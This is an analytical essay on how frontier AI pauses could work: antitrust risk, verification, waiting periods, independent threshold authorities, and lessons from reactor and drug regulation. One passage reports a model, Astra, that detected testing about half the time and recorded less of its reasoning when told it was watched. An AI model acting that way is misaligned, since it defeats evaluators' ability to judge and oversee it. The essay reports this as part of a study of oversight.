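Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares only days before it called for a pause. Scientific American reported suspicions that such warnings were a business strategy, and quoted one person saying that Elon Musk "would never slow down". The offer is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions either way, because the company gives up nothing until rivals agree and someone can check that they have stopped.

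In July, employees of several leading developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which attracted more than 1,200 signatures. The letter asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Musk's support counts against the sceptic's prediction, though he had only endorsed the idea and had not slowed anything down.

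By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. A shared pause would address only the first reason. If Amodei's main reasons are the benefits and his confidence in safety, he thinks *C* is high and *p* is low in the threshold formula, and his rivals' agreement to pause would not change either.

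### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a method called the rule of reason. Courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the justification. A shared pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell products.

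Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and triple damages.

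The legal risk differs between the four versions. Voluntary pausing is the safest version that developers could adopt themselves, because Section 1 requires an agreement and each company decides alone. A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest. A mutual auditor falls in between, because each developer contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A legal requirement largely avoids the problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with each other.

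Felstead notes that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement. The private agreement with the least legal risk therefore does the least to lower a developer's threshold. If the developer in the example thinks there is an even chance that its rivals will join a voluntary pause, it expects a false pause to cost $6 billion, and its threshold is 37.5%.

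The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They claim that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions. Huamani reports that the complaint also cites the employees' letter from July, and that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the case raises the question of where safety collaboration ends and an agreement to restrict innovation begins. The claim may fail because four executives agreeing in public is much less than a contract, but the lawsuit still shows company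 lawyers the legal risk of a real agreement.

Federal officials have shown little interest in an exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson as saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an exemption together. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance in Congress as well. OpenAI says it does not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, but discussing safety is much less risky than agreeing to stop.

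Guidance is more likely than an exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department had already opened a public inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors when Felstead wrote in June. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and that the head of its antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement would be a good template for guidance on sharing news of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on when to train or release their models. Such an agreement is much closer to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent.

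In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Guidance would have limited value to a developer because it commits only the agencies that issue it. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing laws, such as the one protecting joint research ventures, would only partly protect a pacing agreement.

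### Checking that rivals have stopped

How hard a pause is to verify depends on what stops. Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model. A training pause is harder to check, because the computers used for training can also serve customers. A pause in internal use leaves almost no trace outside the company, so the company would have to let someone examine its records.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to check compliance. Whistleblowers could report a secret training run, and cloud providers could cut off a developer's access to computing power during a pause. To confirm that a company is selling the model an auditor approved, a computing provider could compare digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The auditor could also run both models on a secret set of questions and see whether their answers match. These checks are needed because the version of GPT-4 that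 outside auditors tested was not the one OpenAI later released. But many companies keep updating a model after release, so one check would not be enough.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could do much of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi says the companies have not fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator could tell the other developers only whether a particular run had stopped. That would reveal few trade secrets, and the companies would share less of the sensitive information about each other's plans that might concern a court.

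### Developers outside the agreement

A pause among US companies would not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic's proposal would include companies in several countries, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as an extremely complex form of arms control.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies to be less interested in frontier language models because they feared their own government. The last reason is weaker now that companies such as Moonshot sell competitive models abroad. Amodei still considers export controls important, and thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough that a Chinese advance is a manageable risk.

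False alarms partly determine whether pauses stay short. Suppose the three developers in the earlier example test new models four times a year, and each false pause lasts two months. If any alarm stops everyone, they would have about one false pause a year and lose more than two months of progress. A four-month lead could disappear in two years if nothing else changed. If a second test had to confirm each alarm, they would lose only about a week a year. Confirming alarms would therefore make it much easier to leave some developers out of the agreement.

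A company can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but not to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participating developers not to release frontier models openly. If a developer outside the agreement releases one that helps terrorists make a weapon, a shared pause may prevent little of that harm, though it would still protect against faults in the participants' own models.

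### Protection for incumbents

Critics say that the leading companies want a shared pause to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Indian Express quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. Gomez also has an interest, because he competes with those companies, but his objection may still be right.

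Who benefits from a shared pause depends on the terms of the agreement. A pause that applies only to the most capable models should help smaller developers, which can keep improving theirs while the leaders wait. The leaders benefit if the agreement also requires expensive audits of every newcomer or lets existing members decide who may train a large model.

The leaders could also benefit without excluding anyone. If they all stop, they can sell their existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Suppose a shared pause costs each developer $2 billion directly but saves it $3 billion by avoiding training costs and price cuts. *C* is then negative, because each developer gains $1 billion from a false pause, and it would want to pause even if the alarm were almost certainly false. Sharing can therefore lower a threshold that is too high, but it can also push one below the level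 that is best for society. Antitrust law is designed to prevent this situation, which is also a good reason to let someone other than the developers decide when to pause.

### Waiting periods

Developers could avoid arguments about alarms by pausing after every major model, whatever the tests show. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

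Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It pauses one kind of internal use, so the company can still release the model to customers. This keeps the commercial cost low and helps explain why Anthropic was willing to go first. For the longer wait, Amodei wants a law that would bind his rivals too. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem.

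Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait has more effect when AI speeds up research more. During the wait, researchers continue with the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, 14 days of their work would have taken only seven days with it, so they lose seven days. The same calculation gives:

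| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 72 days |

Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If six more generations of models bring AI beyond human control, six such waits would delay that by at most 84 days, and only if research stopped completely each time. If researchers kept working during the waits, at half the speed each new model would have allowed, the delay would be 42 days. At the same half speed, six 90-day waits would delay it by about nine months. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports similar criticism of the whole plan from AI safety experts, and says Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful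 for humans to control.

A waiting period covers the dangerous models that tests miss, and a developer cannot avoid it by demanding stronger evidence, but the developer bears its cost for every model. In the worked example, 98% of models are safe, so 98% of the waits would delay a safe model. When three developers' models are all safe, a shared pause after any single alarm occurs only 27% of the time and costs each developer $0.54 billion on average. A waiting period would be cheaper only if each wait cost a developer less than that, which is plausible for 14 days without a better research tool and much less certain for 90 days.

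Waiting reduces the danger only if someone uses the time well. Testers could spend the 60 to 90 days repeating a doubtful evaluation or looking for faults that appear only in long tasks.

A developer could still try to raise the threshold by disputing which models the proposal covers. The proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none is significant. It might also describe its work as safety research, which the proposal permits, even when the results make the next model more capable.

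### The bird flu pause of 2012

Scientists have already tried a shared pause of about the length Amodei proposes. In January 2012, Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had each produced a virus that passed between ferrets through the air, and critics feared that the viruses could escape from a laboratory or help someone make a weapon.

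The researchers wanted to give governments and health organisations time to discuss the risks and agree on rules. The pause lasted just over a year, much longer than they had planned. When they ended it in January 2013, they said that scientists in countries without settled rules, including the United States, should keep waiting.

The H5N1 pause shows that competitors can stop together without a law or contract. But it involved a few dozen scientists in a small field, many of them dependent on public funding, and none was losing billions of dollars in sales. It is better evidence of how long a pause can last when the people who must approve its end are not ready.

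An AI developer would have to allow for a shared pause lasting longer than planned. Suppose the $2 billion direct cost in the worked example is for a 60-day shared pause, but the developer expects the pause to last six times as long, as the H5N1 pause did. If the cost grows in proportion, a false pause would cost $12 billion and the developer's threshold would be about 55%, higher than for a 60-day pause. A waiting period that ends automatically would avoid much of this uncertainty, but Amodei's proposal would allow an agency to extend it.

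## Thresholds set by an independent authority

When developers agree among themselves on when to pause, the companies that pay for a false pause still choose the threshold. A threshold authority is a body independent of the developers that sets the pause threshold or decides when a model has crossed it. Because it loses no customers during a false pause, the authority in the worked example could pause at a 1% chance of danger, where the developer would wait for 50%. Unlike a compensation fund, it would not have to put a price on a lost lead, and nobody would have to collect damages that the developer cannot pay.

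However, an official who loses nothing from a false pause may also lose little in a disaster. Indifference to the developer's revenue helps only if the official's instructions or career prospects lead them to give proper weight to the damage a disaster would cause.

### Four separate powers

Under a pause rule, someone has to set the threshold, measure the model against it, order the pause and decide when to end it. A law can give these powers to different bodies, but a developer that keeps one of them can weaken the others.

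For the plant sensor in the earlier examples, an authority using society's costs would set the threshold at a reading of 112.6, which misses 4.1% of dangers. If the developer ran the sensor and reported only readings above its own preferred setpoint of 128, 42% of dangers would go unreported, even though the authority's written threshold would still be 112.6.

Honest measurement does not help much if nobody can act on it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. This account is a podcast's summary, and the testers' uncertainty does not show that Astra was dangerous. But an authority with a 1% threshold would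 have needed evidence that the model was safe, while a developer with a 50% threshold could treat the same uncertainty as permission.

The rules for lifting a pause affect both errors. A developer that can resume whenever it likes may do so before anyone has fixed the fault, while an authority with no deadline for its decision can keep a harmless model off the market for years.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a division of powers within a hypothetical US government project to build the most advanced AI. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. A monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risk, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Technical staff, as well as leaders, could trigger an emergency pause. The threshold for reporting a capability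 would be well below the threshold for pausing, so the board would hear about a danger before it had to act. The proposal puts so much independence inside the project because a government that builds its own AI is also in a race.

### Reactor licences and drug trials

US reactor owners do most of the technical work on their own thresholds, including calculating the setpoints. But federal regulations put the safety limits and the settings of the main automatic protections in the operating licence, and to change them an owner must ask the NRC to amend the licence. The shutdown is automatic, so no manager has to choose between safety and revenue when an alarm occurs. The owner can restart the reactor without NRC approval after an ordinary trip, but not after exceeding a safety limit.

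Under this arrangement, the owner contributes knowledge but cannot change the result alone. An AI law could similarly have the developer propose a threshold and a test, and have an agency set both before training begins.

Drug companies face a problem closer to an AI developer's, because they learn about a product's dangers while testing it. In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee periodically reviews the results, which the company does not see. The company, the researchers and the committee agree beforehand on what result should stop the trial.

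The rules for stopping a trial have to account for repeated looks at the data. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but five tests as the data accumulate raise that to about 14%. Under a common schedule devised by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, a trial with five looks stops for success at the first look only if a result that strong would occur by chance at most about five times in a million. By the last look, a chance of about 4% is low enough. Committees usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because the two errors have different consequences.

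Testing an AI model repeatedly during training makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, five tests of a safe model will produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time. A threshold agreed for one test would stop many more safe models if the developer tested more often, and a developer could avoid alarms by testing less. The authority would need to set the number of tests as well as the threshold.

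A monitoring committee's advice can lead a company to abandon an expensive product. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in a group of equal size not taking it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

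Formally, the committee monitoring a drug trial only makes recommendations, and the company decides. The system works partly because a company that ignored a warning about deaths would face lawsuits and pressure from regulators and the doctors running the trial. The committee also has a comparison group, so it can estimate how many deaths the drug caused. An AI authority could not compare the world with and without the model, so it would have to agree on a rule based on capabilities and safeguards instead.

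### Why an authority might need to be more cautious than society

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that society can do better by delegating monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A government that wants more output and jobs than the economy can sustain is tempted to create surprise inflation. Workers and companies expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

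The cost is that such a banker does less to protect output when an unexpected shock hits. A simple version of the model shows both effects. Suppose the government would like output to be 2% above its sustainable level, and shocks typically move output by 2%. Society's loss is the average squared inflation rate plus the average squared distance of output from the government's target. If the banker gives output a weight *b*, where society's weight is 1, average inflation is 2*b*% and the typical swing in output is 2/(1 + *b*)%:

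| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Typical swing in output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2% | 1% | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 7.0 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0% | 2% | 8.0 |

A banker who cares only about inflation is better than one who shares society's preferences, but worse than one who still cares somewhat about output.

Like a promise of low inflation, a promise to pause is easy to make but hard to keep once the alarm sounds. Developers who expected a strict authority to enforce the promise would have a reason to build safeguards earlier. The comparison is limited, though, because an authority that calmly applied society's costs would already have the right threshold in the worked example, and making it more cautious would only add false pauses. Extra caution is useful if lobbying or politics would otherwise pull the authority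 towards the developer's threshold.

Too much caution would be expensive. In the worked example, a model with a clean test result still has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. An authority that gave missed alarms more than about 4.4 times the weight that society does would pause that model too. Each such pause would cost society about $1.5 billion more, on average, than the damage it prevented.

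### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

The NRC did not pay for reactor shutdowns, but it agreed to postpone one when the owner objected. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

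FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the reactor would stop for refuelling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down. In late November the company offered to stop on 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and keep backup equipment available. The NRC accepted and did not issue the order. The reactor ran for 47 days past the date the agency had originally requested.

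While repairing a nozzle in March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was keeping the coolant in, and it was not designed to hold the pressure alone. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million.

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that the wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had driven much of the decision. The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant, although the law allowed a shutdown whenever the agency lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

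The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding about costs, saying that the staff had put safety first and judged that the reactor could run safely until February. The agency had some grounds for this, since it had asked about cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole. The corrosion had probably been developing for several years, so the extra 47 days were a small part of the time the reactor spent in danger.

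Those facts help explain the decision, but they do not show that the NRC used the right threshold. The NRC had a specific reason to suspect a serious fault and could check only by stopping the reactor. The demand for proof probably did more harm than sympathy with the owner's costs. In the worked example, an authority that wrongly counted all $8 billion of the developer's lost business as a cost to society would still pause at a 4.8% chance of danger, so it would act on an alarm with a 15.5% chance of being correct. An authority that demanded proof would ignore the same alarm, even if it gave no weight to the company's revenue.

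The NRC also relied on FirstEnergy, which wanted to keep operating, for much of the evidence it could use to order a shutdown. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections.

### Who would hold the powers over AI

By December 2026, US proposals gave outsiders more power to measure AI models than to stop them. The main exception was a framework that Anthropic (2026), itself a developer, published in June. It would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and answer to the government for the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, and the government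 could block risky models. Each developer would also hire an independent evaluator, with a rating and assignment system to keep it from choosing the most lenient one.

Amodei asked for more in November. According to the news agency Prime, he proposed a law that would let the government impose all three kinds of pause, blocking a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable. To control the pace of the industry, the law could either cap the computing power used for AI research or block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. Amodei prefers the second approach because it rewards developers for improving their safeguards, while a cap only slows the work.

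Nobody yet knows how to measure the gap between capabilities and safeguards well enough to enforce such a rule. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that an authority cannot block models above a threshold until those measures exist. He is right that a precise rule would have to wait, but an agency could apply a cruder one now by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards work and refusing permission if the evidence is poor. The agency would have to choose between a cap on computing and a judgement about capabilities. A cap is easier to check and harder to dispute, but it is less closely connected to danger.

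Embedded evaluators already work in some companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside specialists, such as METR's, work inside a company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank supervisor's agency can order the bank to change its practices, and Anthropic's voluntary commitment gives evaluators no equivalent power.

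The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies and President Trump signed in September, also leaves that power with the companies. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

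On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. A company could meet all of these deadlines without defining when it would pause.

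Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from going faster. In his illustrative model, audits can reduce danger by making companies do more safety work, but only to a limited extent. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common limit on research would lower it to about 4%.

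State proposals have also concentrated on measurement. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm from their models. A certifier could have withdrawn its approval but could not have ordered a halt. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier developers. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own threshold, but if the company set a high threshold, the auditor can only check compliance with it.

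The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. But developers still define most of their own risk tiers under the code of practice. The Commission's power over sales in Europe also does little to limit training or internal use in California.

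| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who can order a pause | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress or an agency | Government or licensed testers | Government | Presumably the government |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer, with evaluators checking | Developer | Developer |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer and its auditor | Developer | Developer |
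| SB 813 as introduced | Private certifier, under a state-approved plan | Private certifier | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer | Developer; Commission can test | Commission, for sales in the EU | Commission |

Of the five versions, only Amodei's would take all four powers from the developer, and it is an outline rather than a bill. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. Trump could still veto a bill.

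### Pressure on the authority

A developer that no longer controls the threshold can try to influence the people who do. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Desai similarly suspects that American companies want barriers against cheaper Chinese models.

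Leading companies could capture the authority in two ways. They could push for expensive procedures that shut out smaller companies, which applying the rules only to the most capable models would prevent. They could also push for a high threshold for themselves. Assigning evaluators to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, would help prevent this, as would banning officials from taking jobs at companies they have just regulated. Davis-Besse suggests that neither of these two measures would be enough, because regulators can come to share a company's view of its costs even without the prospect of a job there.

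Political leaders may also want to avoid pauses. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that it includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. Its job is to keep America in the lead, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). If the same body decided when to halt a leading model, it would have the conflict that Lord Cullen wanted to remove after Piper Alpha. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason in 1974, to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

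Legal independence protects an authority only partly. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a public reason. A threshold written into law, with a duty to publish the reasons for any exception, would at least be harder to relax quietly. For example, an agency that had promised to pause at a 1% risk would have to publish its reasons for allowing 15%.

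### Evidence and expertise

An honest, independent authority could still not know enough. Freedom Bunker reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A company should not be able to win approval by withholding the facts that count against it, though some secrecy is reasonable because rivals would value details of how to speed up AI research. The authority could inspect secret material on the company's premises and treat missing evidence as a reason to delay approval.

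thezvi worries that a company could satisfy the letter of any reporting rule while revealing little, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California law alongside the one it uses itself. This is a better argument for letting evaluators run their own tests than for abandoning the reports. At Davis-Besse, one look at the top of the vessel was worth more than all the paperwork.

Qualified testers are also scarce. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so their authorities would be competing for the same people. The effect of this shortage depends on the rules for late tests. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US scheme in which a government body must evaluate each model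 but cannot block it. The developer may release the model if the evaluation misses a deadline, so the requirement would be weak if the agency had too few staff.

Suppose an agency finishes 60% of its tests on time, and each test catches 90% of dangerous models. If models are released automatically when their tests are late, the agency catches only 54% of dangerous models. If they have to wait for their results instead, it still catches 90%, but its slowness delays four models in ten. The agency could shorten that queue by running a quick test on every model and having its experts examine only those that raise an alarm, which is 11.6% of models in the worked example. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure evaluators have enough funding.

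### Who restrains the authority

A government that can halt any model could use the power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a favoured rival. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports. The usual legal protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. The law could require the agency to publish its evidence, apply the same test to every developer and let a court review its orders quickly. It could also make each pause expire unless the agency renewed it with new reasons. An expiry date would protect a company from an official's grudge, but a dangerous model might be released if the agency ran out of time to renew the pause.

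Even officials with good intentions may be too cautious, while executives tend not to be cautious enough. Officials will be blamed if they allow a model that causes a disaster. They are less likely to be blamed for delaying a model that would have sped up the search for a cure, because the patients who die in the meantime will probably never know it could have helped them.

Drug regulation offers some evidence that an independent authority can set a threshold too cautiously. In a 2019 paper on the US Food and Drug Administration, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how much evidence regulators should require if they weighed the harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was about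 28%, so a single standard for every disease was far too cautious for these patients.

An AI authority could guard against the same mistake by estimating the cost of each pause as well as the danger, and by setting different thresholds for different harms. It could also publish both estimates, so that outsiders could see when it was demanding too little or too much evidence of danger.
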